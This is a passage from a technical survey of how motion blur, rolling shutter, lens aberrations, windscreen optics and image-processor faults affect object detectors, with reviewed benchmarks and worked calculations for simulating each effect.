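To find out which of these details matter, Rim and colleagues mounted two cameras behind one lens, with a beam splitter between them. One camera took a blurred picture with a 100-millisecond exposure while the other took nine sharp ones of 5 milliseconds each. They collected 13,358 blurred pictures with the handheld device. They then blurred the sharp pictures by several methods, trained the same deblurring network on each version, and tested every network on real blurred pictures. The table gives the PSNR of the restored images in decibels (higher is better).

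| Training images | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Average of finished frames | 30.12 |
| Average in linear light | 30.90 |
| The same, with interpolated frames | 30.20 |
| The same, with Gaussian noise | 31.77 |
| The same, with simulated clipping | 31.83 |
| The same, with photon and read noise and an ISP | 32.06 |
| Real blurred pictures | 32.53 |

Interpolation made the blur smoother, but the network performed worse. Rim and colleagues explain that averaging more frames removes more noise, while a real blurred picture still has noise from its exposure. Adding noise after averaging brought the largest improvement in the table. Adding clipping made little difference overall because about half of the test pictures had few or no clipped pixels. On the other half, it raised the score from 30.28 to 30.47.

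The best settings differed between cameras. Rim and colleagues started from GoPro, a widely used set of high-speed videos, and replaced the Gaussian noise with the measured noise and ISP of a Sony camera. The score rose from 29.95 to 30.32 decibels on real photographs from that camera, but fell from 31.41 to 30.48 on BSD, a collection from a different camera.

In the same experiment, a network trained on random blur kernels, with clipping, noise and the Sony ISP added, did almost as well on the Sony photographs as one trained on real blur (30.75 decibels against 30.79). For these photographs, the exact path of the blur apparently mattered less than the sensor and ISP effects that followed. This is less likely to hold in traffic, where objects move in different directions at different speeds. All these scores measure how well a network restores a picture, and a detector may react to other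 details.

*iPhoneBlur* (2026) measures how much fine detail blurring removes, relative to the variation between images. The real photographs in its comparison score 2.24, GoPro's averaged frames 2.81, and its own simulated blur 2.32. GoPro's frames have lost too much detail, as would happen if averaging had also removed noise. iPhoneBlur's simulation comes closer to the real photographs, but a match on one measure doesn't prove that a simulation is right. In *BOCCHI*, Chen (2026) considers GoPro-style data unfit for testing programs that find the blurred parts of a picture, and provides 633 real photographs from five cameras with those parts outlined by hand.

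### What blur does to detectors and trackers

Sayed and Brostow tested Faster R-CNN on 5,000 COCO images blurred with random camera paths of five lengths. The longest path is nominally 96 pixels, and the table gives the others in proportion. A jerky path doubles back on itself, so the visible smear can be much shorter than the path. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, in per cent.

| Path length (pixels) | Unmodified detector | Deblurring first | Trained on blur, labels off-centre | Trained on blur, labels centred |
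|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 49.2 | 53.8 | 54.9 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| 19 | 15.8 | 30.3 | 40.8 | 46.9 |
| 48 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| 96 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 25.7 | 31.4 |

A path of about 10 pixels cost the unmodified detector 44% of its score. Training on blurred images recovered most of this loss, at a price of 2 points on sharp images. (The supplement prints identical figures for all three kinds of camera movement, although its text describes differences between them, so these may be averages.)

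Sayed and Brostow also tested on real blur, using photographs that Rim and others had taken with paired cameras. The photographs had no object labels, so Sayed and Brostow ran a stronger detector on the sharp photograph in each pair and used its boxes as labels. The unmodified detector scored 42.4% on the sharp photographs and 29.0% on the blurred ones. The detector trained on simulated blur, with centred labels, scored 40.9% and 35.6%, so the training carried over to real blur.

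Deblurring improved detection on simulated blur but not on real blur, so testing it only with simulated kernels would have overstated its benefit. On simulated motion paths of 10 pixels, it raised the unmodified detector's score by almost 10 points. On the real blurred photographs, the score went from 29.0% to 28.8%, and on their sharp counterparts it dropped to 31.5%.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, made a similar comparison for classifiers, testing networks on 1,000 blurry photographs they collected from the internet and on the four simulated blurs of *ImageNet-C*. The networks ranked in a similar order on both, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a strong validation of synthetic benchmarks. However, the improvements differed in size. The best training method cut ResNet-50's error from 61% to 39% on simulated motion blur, but only from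 58.7% to 51.7% on the real photographs. The real photographs include both motion blur and poor focus, and there are no sharp versions to compare them with, so some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with blur.

Mild blur can seem to help tracking. In *Effects of Blur and Deblurring to Visual Object Tracking*, Guo, Feng and colleagues (2019) averaged 2, 4, 8 or 16 frames of 240-frame-per-second videos and ran 23 programs that follow one object through a video. Averaging two frames improved tracking for 17 programs, but averaging 16 improved it for only two. Guo and colleagues think mild blur helps because the averaged frames hold more information about the target. Less noise could also explain the improvement, since averaging two frames cuts independent noise by about 30%. A real camera with a longer exposure would not reduce noise in quite the same way. Nor could an ordinary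 camera produce their strongest blur, which spans 67 milliseconds, because the finished videos have a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

### Where the label belongs

A smeared object has no single position, so the tester has to choose one for the label. Suppose the label marks a pedestrian, 20 pixels wide, where she appears in the sharp photograph, and the blur smears her 20 pixels to the right. Her average position during the exposure is then 10 pixels to the right of the label. A detector that draws a box of the correct size around that position gets an IoU of 10/30, or 0.33, and the test counts a false alarm and a missed pedestrian.

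Sayed and Brostow found this mismatch in the motion blur of *ImageNet-C* and of the detection benchmark that Michaelis and colleagues built on it. They correct it by shifting each kernel so that its centre of mass lies in the middle, which puts the label at the object's average position. Using this correction in training raises scores by up to 6.6 points, as shown in the last two columns of the table.

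With centred kernels, enlarging the boxes to cover everywhere the object was during the exposure changed the unmodified detector's score by less than one point at every path length, so bad labels explain very little of its collapse. A detector trained and tested on the larger boxes scored 38.4% at the longest path, against 31.4% with boxes of the original size.

For a car, the better choice depends on how the bounding box will be used. A program that plans a path around a pedestrian needs her position at a known time, which a box around the whole smear doesn't give. The middle of the exposure is a sensible time to choose, as long as the planner accounts for the pedestrian's movement since then. Guo and colleagues also take their labels from the middle frames.

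### The geometry of a rolling shutter

If a sensor takes 30 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows, each row starts 30 microseconds after the row above. An object 200 rows tall takes 6 milliseconds to read from top to bottom. If it crosses the image at 1,000 pixels per second, its lower edge appears 6 pixels further along than its upper edge, and the object leans by that amount. In general,

lean = speed × height × readout time / number of rows

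with the speed in pixels per second and the height in rows. The exposure time does not appear in the formula, so an image without any visible blur can still have the full lean.

Vertical motion changes an object's recorded height instead. If the same object moves down the image at 1,000 pixels per second, the readout takes longer to reach its bottom edge and records it as 206 rows tall. If it moves up at that speed, it is recorded as 194 rows tall. Turning the camera makes the whole scene lean, and vibration makes straight edges wavy.

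A simulation needs the readout time of the real camera, which manufacturers don't always publish. *Rolling Shutter Camera Self-Calibration* (Zhang, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio of readout time to frame time from ordinary image sequences, without a printed target. Anyone who knows the frame rate can then work out the time per row.

### Giving each row its own time

The most direct way to simulate rolling shutter is to render a complete image for each row and keep only that row, so an image with 1,080 rows takes 1,080 renderings. Warping a finished photograph is much faster, but it requires knowing the depth and speed of everything in the photograph, and it leaves holes where hidden background should have come into view.

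Patakin, Shirokov and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, need only one rendering. Their simulator, XSIM, reconstructs streets from the recordings of real test cars and represents them as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. It assumes that during one image the camera and every road user move and turn at constant speed. The difficulty is circular: the row in which a point appears depends on when the camera records it, and that time depends on the row. XSIM solves this by repeated correction:

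1. It assumes that the camera records the point at the middle of the readout and calculates where the point would appear.
2. It looks up the time at which the sensor reads that place in the image.
3. It moves the camera and the object to where they would be at that time and calculates the point's place again.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the time stops changing.

The sensor from the previous example reads row 500 at the middle of the readout. At that moment, a point moving down at 1,000 pixels per second is in row 250. The sensor read that row 7.5 milliseconds earlier, when the point was 7.5 rows higher, in row 242.5. The sensor read row 242.5 slightly earlier still, 7.725 milliseconds before the middle. Repeating the calculation gives 7.732 milliseconds, and further rounds change almost nothing. XSIM uses the Newton–Raphson method, which takes one or two fewer rounds than this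 repetition.

Patakin and colleagues tested the effect on six scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset by rendering frames left out of the reconstruction. The PSNR was 30.03 decibels when they simulated the camera's rolling shutter and 28.95 when they didn't, which corresponds to a 13% larger typical pixel error. They did not run a detector on the images. Their equations give each point a single moment rather than an exposure interval, so they reproduce the lean caused by rolling shutter but not motion blur. Testing both effects would require adding up several renderings, with each row's times spread over that row's exposure.

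XSIM stores the positions of the camera and the road users for the middle of the readout. *Minimal Solvers for Full DoF Motion Estimation from Asynchronous Tracks* (2025), which calculates motion from points recorded at different times, also counts time from the middle row. This convention is convenient but can produce wrong labels. The sensor reads row 900 about 12 milliseconds after row 500, so an object there that moves at 1,000 pixels per second appears 12 pixels away from its stored position. If the object is 100 pixels wide, a box at the stored position has an IoU of only 0.79 with the object in the image. To get correct boxes, a simulator has to project the corners of each object using the same row times as the image. A label in metres should keep the stored position and state its time.

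### Detection and depth under a rolling shutter

In *Let's Roll*, Hu, Datta and colleagues (2023) compared detectors on rolling-shutter images and on global-shutter images, in which all rows are exposed at the same time. They rendered city streets in a game engine at 32,400 frames per second and built each rolling-shutter image by taking one row from each of 1,080 frames. They trained and tested two detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR, separately on each kind of image. Pedestrians walked at up to 2 metres per second in one pair of datasets and moved ten times as fast in the other.

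| Detector and speed | mAP at IoU 0.5: global | mAP at IoU 0.5: rolling | mAP at IoU 0.5 to 0.95: global | mAP at IoU 0.5 to 0.95: rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, normal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| DETR, normal | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| YOLOv8, fast | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DETR, fast | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the rolling shutter hardly affects whether a detector finds a pedestrian but makes it harder for the detector to draw an accurate box. The equal scores at an IoU of 0.5 are plausible, since a lean of a few pixels barely changes a box. The drop in the stricter score, which requires closer overlap, probably has another cause. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 10 metres away who walks at 2 metres per second crosses the image at 200 pixels per second. If she is 200 rows tall, the shutter makes her lean by about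 1 pixel. At ten times the speed she would lean by 12, yet the stricter scores fell less for the fast pedestrians than for the slow ones.

The labels are the more likely cause of the loss. The game engine generated the boxes for the global-shutter images, while people drew those for the rolling-shutter images by hand. In the training images with normal walking speed, the hand-drawn boxes were 29% smaller on average, which a lean of 1 pixel cannot explain. Projecting the engine's boxes with the correct row times would remove this difference and show how much of the loss remains.

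The same doubt applies to the most important case in testing, a detector trained without rolling-shutter images. YOLOv8 trained on global-shutter images scored 0.63 at an IoU of 0.5 on rolling-shutter images of a mixture of slow and fast pedestrians, compared with 0.82 after training on rolling-shutter images. Part of that gap may come from the two styles of bounding box. Deliberate interference can do far more harm than ordinary motion. In *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues used it to hide up to 75% of the objects that detectors had previously found.

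Depth estimation is sensitive to much smaller shifts than detection is. Two cameras 20 centimetres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, record an object 10 metres away at positions that differ by 20 pixels. If both sensors read the same row at the same time, the object leans equally in both images and the difference stays correct. If one sensor runs a millisecond late and the object crosses the image at 1,000 pixels per second, the difference is off by 1 pixel and the estimated distance by about half a metre. A detector would still find the object in both images, so a test that reports only average precision would not reveal the error.

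## Lens blur and colour fringes

A lens blurs an image even when nothing in the scene moves. It spreads the light from each point over a patch of the sensor, called the point spread function (PSF). Within a small region of the image, the blurred picture is the sharp one with every point replaced by a copy of this patch, scaled to the point's brightness. This operation is convolution.

Engineers often summarise sharpness with the modulation transfer function (MTF), which gives the share of contrast that smooth black and white stripes keep, depending on how fine they are. The MTF is the magnitude of the PSF's Fourier transform divided by its value at zero frequency. The finest pattern a sensor can record repeats every 2 pixels, which is the Nyquist frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel. For a Gaussian PSF with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the MTF at frequency f is exp(−2π²f²). Stripes that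 repeat every 8 pixels keep 73% of their contrast, those every 4 pixels keep 29%, and those every 2 pixels keep less than 1%.

A simulation needs more information than the modulation transfer function (MTF) provides. A point spread function (PSF) with a tail to the left has the same MTF as its mirror image, which has the tail to the right. An MTF plot alone also cannot separate the individual lens errors, according to *know the optical aberrations*, a page by the lens maker Schneider-Kreuznach.

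### How the PSF varies

A single point spread function (PSF) describes the blur in only a small part of the image. Towards the edge, light passes through the lens at a steeper angle, so the blurred image of a point usually grows and stretches, in a direction that depends on the point's position around the centre. The PSF also varies with wavelength.

When a lens is focused on infinity, nearby objects blur more the closer they are. A point at distance Z becomes a disc about F × D / Z wide, where F is the focal length and D is the aperture diameter. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) models a lens similar to those in cars, with a focal length of 5.8 millimetres and an aperture 2.9 millimetres wide. On a sensor with 3-micron pixels, a point 1 metre away becomes a disc 5.6 pixels wide, and a point 5 metres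 away becomes a disc about 1 pixel wide. Tests of parking cameras therefore have to account for how blur changes with distance, which tests on distant traffic can ignore.

Heat changes the focus because the lens and its holder expand. If warming moves the sensor of this camera 10 microns out of focus, every distant point becomes a disc 5 microns wide, or 1.7 pixels. This blurs the whole view, including the small, distant objects for which sharpness matters most.

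### Zernike terms

An ideal lens turns light from a point into a spherical wave that converges on one spot on the sensor. In a real lens, parts of this wave run slightly ahead or behind. Lens designers describe the error as a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike terms, each multiplied by a coefficient measured in wavelengths of light. In the table, ρ is the distance from the centre of the aperture (1 at the rim) and φ is the angle around it.

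| Term | Shape of the error | What a point of light becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 2ρ² − 1 | A round patch |
| Astigmatism | ρ² cos 2φ | A small cross, or a line if defocus is added |
| Coma | (3ρ³ − 2ρ) cos φ | A comet with a tail to one side |
| Spherical aberration | 6ρ⁴ − 6ρ² + 1 | A bright core with a halo |
| Trefoil | ρ³ cos 3φ | A three-pointed star |

A simulation turns the coefficients into a blurred image in five steps:

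1. It adds up the terms to get W, the error of the wave in wavelengths at each point of the aperture.
2. It calculates exp(2πiW) inside the aperture and sets everything outside to zero.
3. It takes the Fourier transform and squares the magnitude, which gives the PSF.
4. It scales the PSF so that its values add up to 1 and the blur leaves the overall brightness unchanged.
5. It does this separately for red, green and blue, and convolves each colour with its own PSF.

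Zernike terms can also describe a badly assembled camera. Müller and colleagues moved the second of the five glass elements in their car-type lens sideways by 10 microns. Three quarters of the way from the centre of the image to its edge, this shift rotated the PSF and added astigmatism and coma.

### Two kinds of colour fringe

A lens with lateral chromatic aberration magnifies different colours by different amounts. Suppose the red image is 0.2% larger than the green one. A point 1,000 pixels from the centre in green is then 1,002 pixels from it in red. A white post there has a red fringe 2 pixels wide on its outer side and a cyan one on its inner side. The shift falls to half a pixel at 250 pixels from the centre and to zero at the centre.

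A program can simulate colour fringes by rescaling the red and blue channels in linear light and leaving green unchanged. To get the new red value at position (x, y), measured from the optical centre, it reads the original red channel at (x/1.002, y/1.002), interpolating between pixels. It does the same for blue with a different factor. It then simulates clipping, noise, colour filters and the ISP. In some lenses the factor changes with distance from the centre, so a careful simulation takes it from a lens design or a measurement.

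Longitudinal chromatic aberration means that colours come into focus at different distances behind the lens. If green is sharp on the sensor, red and blue are slightly out of focus, and bright edges have coloured halos even at the centre of the image. The simulation needs blur instead of magnification:

1. Find the focus error of each colour. Suppose red comes into focus 12 microns behind the sensor.
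2. Work out each colour's PSF. With an aperture half as wide as the focal length, the red disc is 6 microns wide, or 2 pixels on the 3-micron sensor.
3. Blur each channel with its own PSF, before clipping and noise.

Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, use a simpler model that mixes up the two kinds. For "lateral" aberration, they shift whole colour channels by a constant amount, and for "longitudinal" aberration they enlarge the green channel, which is actually the lateral effect. A constant shift is wrong almost everywhere. If the red channel moves 2 pixels to the right, the fringe is correct at the right edge of the lens in the example. At the centre there is a fringe of 2 pixels where there should be none, and at the left edge the fringe points the wrong way. (A glass element mounted off-centre can add a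 roughly constant shift, but the radial pattern remains.)

Shifting the colours by the same amount across the whole image may not have mattered for Carlson and colleagues, who wanted to improve training. They added colour fringes, blur, exposure changes, noise and colour shifts to 2,975 computer-generated street images. A detector trained on both the original and altered images scored 61.9% average precision for cars on real KITTI photographs, compared with 54.6% for one trained on the originals alone. The experiment does not show how much the fringes contributed. In a test, however, a constant shift would produce failures at the centre of the image that the real lens could not cause.

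Many ISPs remove lateral fringes by rescaling the colour channels, so a simulation of such a camera should apply the same correction after adding the fringes.

### Bent lines and moved labels

Geometric distortion moves all colours together. In a common model, a point at distance r from the centre moves to r(1 + kr²), where r is measured in focal lengths. With k = −0.1 and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 500 pixels from the centre moves inwards by 12.5 pixels, and one at 1,000 pixels moves by 100. Wide-angle lenses need more terms, and fisheye lenses need a different formula.

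The labels have to move with the pixels. For a bounding box, a program should move many points along the object's outline and draw a new box around them, because the straight sides of a lorry become curves that can bulge out of a box drawn from the moved corners alone. For segmentation labels, it should copy the class of the nearest pixel, since interpolating between class 2 (say, road) and class 4 (pedestrian) would produce class 3, which could be an unrelated class.

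### Disc blur and realistic blur

The defocus test in *ImageNet-C* spreads every point over an even disc that is the same size for all colours and positions. This is a fair model of a perfect lens that is badly out of focus. A disc 10 pixels wide removes stripes that repeat about every 8 pixels, and slightly finer stripes reappear faintly with black and white swapped. Many other tests use a Gaussian blur, which has no sharp rim and only makes stripes fainter.

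*Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) tests whether the shape of the blur matters. Its benchmark, *OpticsBench*, blurs photographs with four kinds of lens error: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus with spherical aberration. For each of the five severity levels, the researchers adjusted the Zernike coefficients in steps of 0.1 wavelengths until the blur matched the *ImageNet-C* disc as closely as possible in MTF and in its effect on test charts. The PSFs also differ between colours. In the underlying lens model, the defocus coefficient is 0.33 wavelengths for red, 0.11 for green and −0.42 for blue, so red and blue light focus on opposite sides of the sensor.

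The 2025 paper extends the test to detectors. Eight detectors averaged 46.8% mAP on clean COCO images and 25.7% on the blurred ones. They mostly failed by missing objects. Eliminating missed objects would add an estimated 6.0 points of average precision on clean images and 14.4 on blurred ones. The estimated gain from eliminating wrong classes rose from 2.7 to 5.3 points with blur, while the gain from eliminating badly placed boxes fell from 6.4 to 5.6.

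Müller and colleagues also trained a version of Faster R-CNN on images blurred with the lens PSFs. The table compares its mAP (%) with that of the ordinary version. On clean images, the two score almost the same, 37.7% and 37.8%.

| Blur | Ordinary, level 1 | Ordinary, level 3 | Ordinary, level 5 | Trained on lens PSFs, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 26.8 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 19.1 |
| Astigmatism | 23.8 | 13.4 | 5.7 | 21.1 |
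| Coma | 25.5 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 21.2 |
| Defocus and spherical | 25.4 | 15.4 | 8.6 | 27.1 |
| Trefoil | 29.4 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 27.8 |

At level 3, the ordinary detector scores nearly the same under the disc as under the lens errors. At level 5, it scores 1.7 times as high under trefoil as under the disc. The difference is clearer with training, which adds 11.7 points under defocus with spherical aberration but only 3.6 under the disc. A network can evidently learn to cope with particular PSF shapes, so testing a trained detector with disc blur would underestimate how well it handles its own lens.

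The PSFs must also be centred. The brightest part of a coma PSF sits to one side, and in *OpticsBench* the PSF's centre of mass was up to 1.7 pixels off-centre. This shifted objects away from their labels and lowered the detectors' scores at level 5, much as off-centre motion blur does. Müller and colleagues corrected the offset for the detector tests.

### Blur from real lens designs

*OpticsBench* exaggerates one lens error at a time, and its strongest errors are worse than those of most real lenses. For the 2025 paper, Müller and colleagues therefore collected 718 published photographic lens designs and selected 100 covering the full range of quality. They traced rays through each lens for three wavelengths at five distances from the image centre. They chose a pixel size for each lens so that stripes at the Nyquist frequency kept about 20% of their contrast.

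On 1,000 COCO images, the average mAP of the eight detectors fell from 47.0% to 38.6%. It was 40.9% with PSFs from the centre of the lens and 35.7% with PSFs from near the edge. The average ranged from about 20% to 45% across lenses and closely followed their measured sharpness. A car camera therefore needs separate tests for objects near the edge, where a pedestrian may be about to step into the road.

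The results depend on the assumed pixel sizes, since the same lens blur covers more pixels when they are smaller. The simulation also adds blur to finished photographs, which already contain blur from their own lenses and have clipped highlights. It leaves out sensor noise and the ISP.

Anyone simulating a whole driving image has to decide how finely to vary the point spread function (PSF) across it. The survey *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) lists an experiment with 10,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K, in which a simulated three-element lens lowered average precision from 61% to between 54% and 55%. Using simpler approximations of the lens changed this result little. This suggests that a moderately coarse grid of PSFs is enough for estimating an average score, though the coarseness could still matter for small objects in one corner.

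### Whether the ranking of models changes

In both papers, Müller and colleagues compare model rankings using Kendall's coefficient, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Across about 70 ImageNet classifiers, the average coefficient between rankings under disc blur and under the lens errors is 0.28 in the 2023 paper and 0.21 at level 4 in the 2025 paper. Müller and colleagues conclude that disc blur is only a weak substitute for real lens errors.

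A coefficient of 0.21 would mean that about 40% of the pairs of classifiers swap order, which is hard to believe. Average accuracy on the lens PSFs ranges from 14% for AlexNet to 50% for ResNet152, and a network as weak as AlexNet should rank near the bottom under any blur. The coefficients are even lower at level 1, even though accuracy on clean images roughly predicts the ranking there, according to the 2025 paper.

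Both papers' detailed results for networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes give different evidence. The 2023 paper covers five of these networks. At level 3, each lens error reverses the order of only one of the ten pairs of networks relative to disc blur, which gives a coefficient of 0.8. The networks in a reversed pair are never more than 2.3 percentage points apart. The low coefficients for the large group may therefore come from a calculation error.

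The results for detectors are mixed. On NuImages, a collection of driving scenes, eight detectors ranked in the same order under the mildest disc blur as under defocus with spherical aberration. The rank correlation coefficient was 0.79 for coma, 0.50 for trefoil and 0.29 for astigmatism, but the detectors' scores were close together, and these figures could contain the same mistake. With the 100 real lens designs, the eight detectors tested on COCO kept their clean-image order, except that two neighbours swapped places.

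The strength of the blur can also change a ranking. A large vision transformer came first of 12 classifiers on *OpticsBench* but only sixth on the milder blur of the real lenses. Disc blur is probably good enough to tell a robust model from a fragile one. But a tester needs the actual camera's PSFs at realistic strength to choose between two close models or to predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

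### Looking through a windscreen

Many driver-assistance cameras are mounted behind the windscreen, and its curved glass acts as a weak extra lens. The optical errors it introduces vary between car models, and a network trained on images taken through one windscreen may have to work behind a different one. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which windscreen errors reduced the accuracy of traffic-sign recognition by up to 10%.

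Wolf and colleagues measured the wavefront error of a real windscreen, described it with Zernike terms and calculated the PSF. They kept only defocus and astigmatism, because higher terms are usually smaller. The simulation reproduced the MTF measured by photographing a black square through the same windscreen. They then simulated many windscreens with random coefficients between −1 and 1 wavelength and applied the resulting blur to KITTI images. The KITTI camera sat on the car's roof, so no windscreen had already blurred the images.

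Defocus harmed a segmentation network more than astigmatism did. The two measures that the industry uses to accept or reject windscreens, refractive power and the MTF at half the Nyquist frequency, predicted the network's mIoU poorly. Engineers measure refractive power, the strength of the glass as a lens, only horizontally and vertically, so they miss diagonal astigmatism. The MTF at a single frequency does not capture coarser or finer detail. The Strehl ratio, the height of the PSF's peak relative to that of a perfect lens, followed mIoU much more closely. A windscreen could therefore pass the usual inspection and still blur the image enough to harm the network.

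Blur also made the network overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) proposes a network that estimates the windscreen's Zernike coefficients while segmenting the image, then uses those coefficients to correct the confidence values.

The random coefficients do not follow the distribution found in real windscreens, so the experiments cannot measure how much accuracy a typical car loses. Each simulated windscreen also has a single PSF for the whole image, which suits the narrow view of a telephoto camera better than a wide one.

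### Blur, sampling and noise in satellite images

*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tests how a lens defect combined with other camera limits affects ship detection on board satellites, where the images have not yet been sharpened or cleaned on the ground. It uses 47 scenes at 50 centimetres per pixel, with more than 24,000 labelled ships. The simulation blurs each image to a chosen MTF, reduces it to 1 or 2 metres per pixel, and then adds noise whose variance rises with brightness, which is the order in which these effects occur in a real camera.

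The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5, in per cent, for three small detectors. The first figure is for images at 1 metre per pixel and the second for images at 2 metres per pixel. The reference images have an MTF of 0.10 at the Nyquist frequency, and strong blur lowers this to 0.005. Strong noise lowers the signal-to-noise setting from 100 to 5 for dark areas and from 250 to 10 for bright areas.

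| Images | YOLOv5s | YOLOX-S | NanoDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 38.3 / 32.0 | 33.6 / 30.1 | 27.1 / 24.6 |
| Strong blur | 32.7 / 25.6 | 29.6 / 28.6 | 24.6 / 22.9 |
| Strong noise | 33.1 / 22.7 | 31.5 / 24.1 | 23.9 / 19.3 |
| Both | 23.0 / 16.6 | 25.1 / 16.8 | 20.1 / 13.1 |

In five of the six cases, blur and noise together caused a larger loss than the sum of their individual losses, an effect that testing each defect separately would miss. YOLOv5s at 1 metre per pixel lost 5.6 points to blur and 5.2 to noise, but 15.3 to both. Blur weakens the contrast of fine detail, and noise can then hide what is left.

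Coarser sampling lowered the scores most consistently, by 6.7 points on average for YOLOv5s and 5.0 for YOLOX-S. Moderate blur or noise often made little difference, and some slightly degraded images gave higher scores. The study trained each detector only once per setting, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

These detectors, like those in Liu and colleagues' exposure tests, were trained on images with the same degradation as their test images, so the scores are most useful to an engineer choosing a lens and sensor before launch. If a satellite's focus drifts in orbit, its detector will have learned from sharper images than it now receives, and its score could fall considerably more.

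## Image processor faults and broken hardware

Even when the lens and the exposure are right, faulty software or electronics can spoil an image. The image signal processor may load the wrong settings, a pixel may stop working, or a loose cable may cause part of a frame to be lost. Some of these faults produce pictures unlike anything in a detector's training data, such as a street with red and blue swapped.

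### Changing one step of the ISP

The most reliable way to simulate an ISP fault is to process the same raw images twice with a software ISP, once correctly and once with a single step altered. Every later step then works on the wrong values, as it would in the camera. A tester who has only finished photographs must first use the approximate inversion described earlier to undo the processing back to the faulty step, and then rerun the remaining steps.

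A wrong black level mostly affects dark areas. Suppose a 12-bit sensor reads 256 in total darkness, but the ISP subtracts only 192. Black then keeps a raw value of 64, about 1.6% of the range. If white balance doubles this in red and multiplies it by 1.7 in blue, an ordinary gamma curve then raises it to final values of 54 in red, 39 in green and 50 in blue. Shadows turn purple, while the green value of a surface at 20% of full brightness rises only from 123 to 126. Subtracting 320 instead would turn the darkest 64 levels of the signal black, and at night those levels could include a pedestrian in dark clothes.

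Lenses deliver less light to the corners of an image than to its centre, and the ISP brightens the corners to compensate. In a simple lens, the amount of light falls with the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the axis, so a point 30 degrees off the axis receives 56% as much as the centre. A grey of 128 at that point becomes 99 without the correction and 166 if the ISP applies it twice. A simulation can multiply the raw image by a map of these factors, with a separate map for each colour if the real camera's corners also change tint.

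The simulation creates a white-balance fault by multiplying red and blue by the wrong gains before applying the gamma curve. A red gain 30% too high raises the red value of a grey pixel from 128 to 144, and roads, clouds and white cars all turn pink. *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (Molloy, Deegan and colleagues, 2023) imitated white-balance errors by rotating every colour around the colour wheel in steps of 60 degrees. Rotation leaves grey surfaces grey, so it misses the most visible effect of the real fault.

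Demosaicing software uses a map of which colour filter covers each pixel. If the map has red and blue swapped, brake lights turn blue. Testers can reproduce this by giving the software the wrong filter pattern. Leaving out the gamma curve darkens the picture, so a surface at 20% of full brightness has a finished value of 51 out of 255 instead of 123. To simulate missing noise reduction, testers need a raw image that still contains its noise, because a finished photograph has already lost most of it.

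The tester simulates excessive JPEG compression by saving the finished picture at a lower quality. Video compression stores many frames only as changes from earlier ones. If a camera running at 30 frames per second sends one complete frame each second, an error in that frame can persist through the next 29.

In *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*, Baris, Li and colleagues combined compression with a partly blocked lens. Training on compressed and obstructed images improved detection by up to 35%. But even after retraining, performance fell by up to 90% when the obstruction affected more than 80% of the pixels.

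### Dead pixels and banding

A dead pixel always reads black, and a hot or stuck one always reads too bright. New bad pixels appear throughout a camera's life, probably because cosmic rays damage the silicon. For a realistic test, the tester adds bad pixels to the raw image and leaves the image processor's dead-pixel correction on, or switches it off to simulate a failed correction.

A bad pixel that correction misses affects its neighbours during demosaicing. In the simplest method, a dead red pixel darkens the red values of its eight neighbours, which take half or a quarter of their red from it. *Dynamic bad pixel correction in bayer images on GPU*, a guide from a maker of image-processing software, warns that traces can remain on the neighbours if correction happens only after demosaicing. Painting a black dot on a finished picture does not reproduce these effects on the neighbouring pixels.

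Banding consists of parallel stripes, often caused by electrical interference while the sensor reads out its rows. If a sensor reads 1,000 rows in 30 milliseconds and the interference repeats 1,000 times per second, the stripes repeat every 33 rows. At 30 frames per second, they shift by a third of that distance between frames. A simulation can add a wave with this period to the rows of the raw image, with its strength set in electrons. The gamma curve then makes the stripes most visible in the shadows, as in a real camera. *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications* (Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto, 2020) presents a method for measuring how car sensors respond to electrical noise. Such measurements could be used to set the strength of the simulated wave.

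### Torn, stale and damaged frames

A camera system stores frames in memory before the detector reads them. If the detector reads a frame while the camera is still overwriting it, one part of the picture is new and the other is old. At 30 frames per second, an object crossing the image at 500 pixels per second is split into two parts that are about 17 pixels out of line.

If the memory stops updating, the detector keeps receiving an old frame. The test has to use the labels for the current moment, because the old frame is intact and average precision will not fall if detections are scored against that frame's own labels. In the 0.1 seconds covered by three missed frames, a cyclist who is 40 pixels wide and crosses at 500 pixels per second moves 50 pixels, so the detector's box no longer overlaps her. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour moves 2.8 metres in the same time.

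A stale camera frame also does not match the data from the car's other sensors. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, 2023) covers 27 kinds of corruption for 3D object detectors, including a group of alignment faults.

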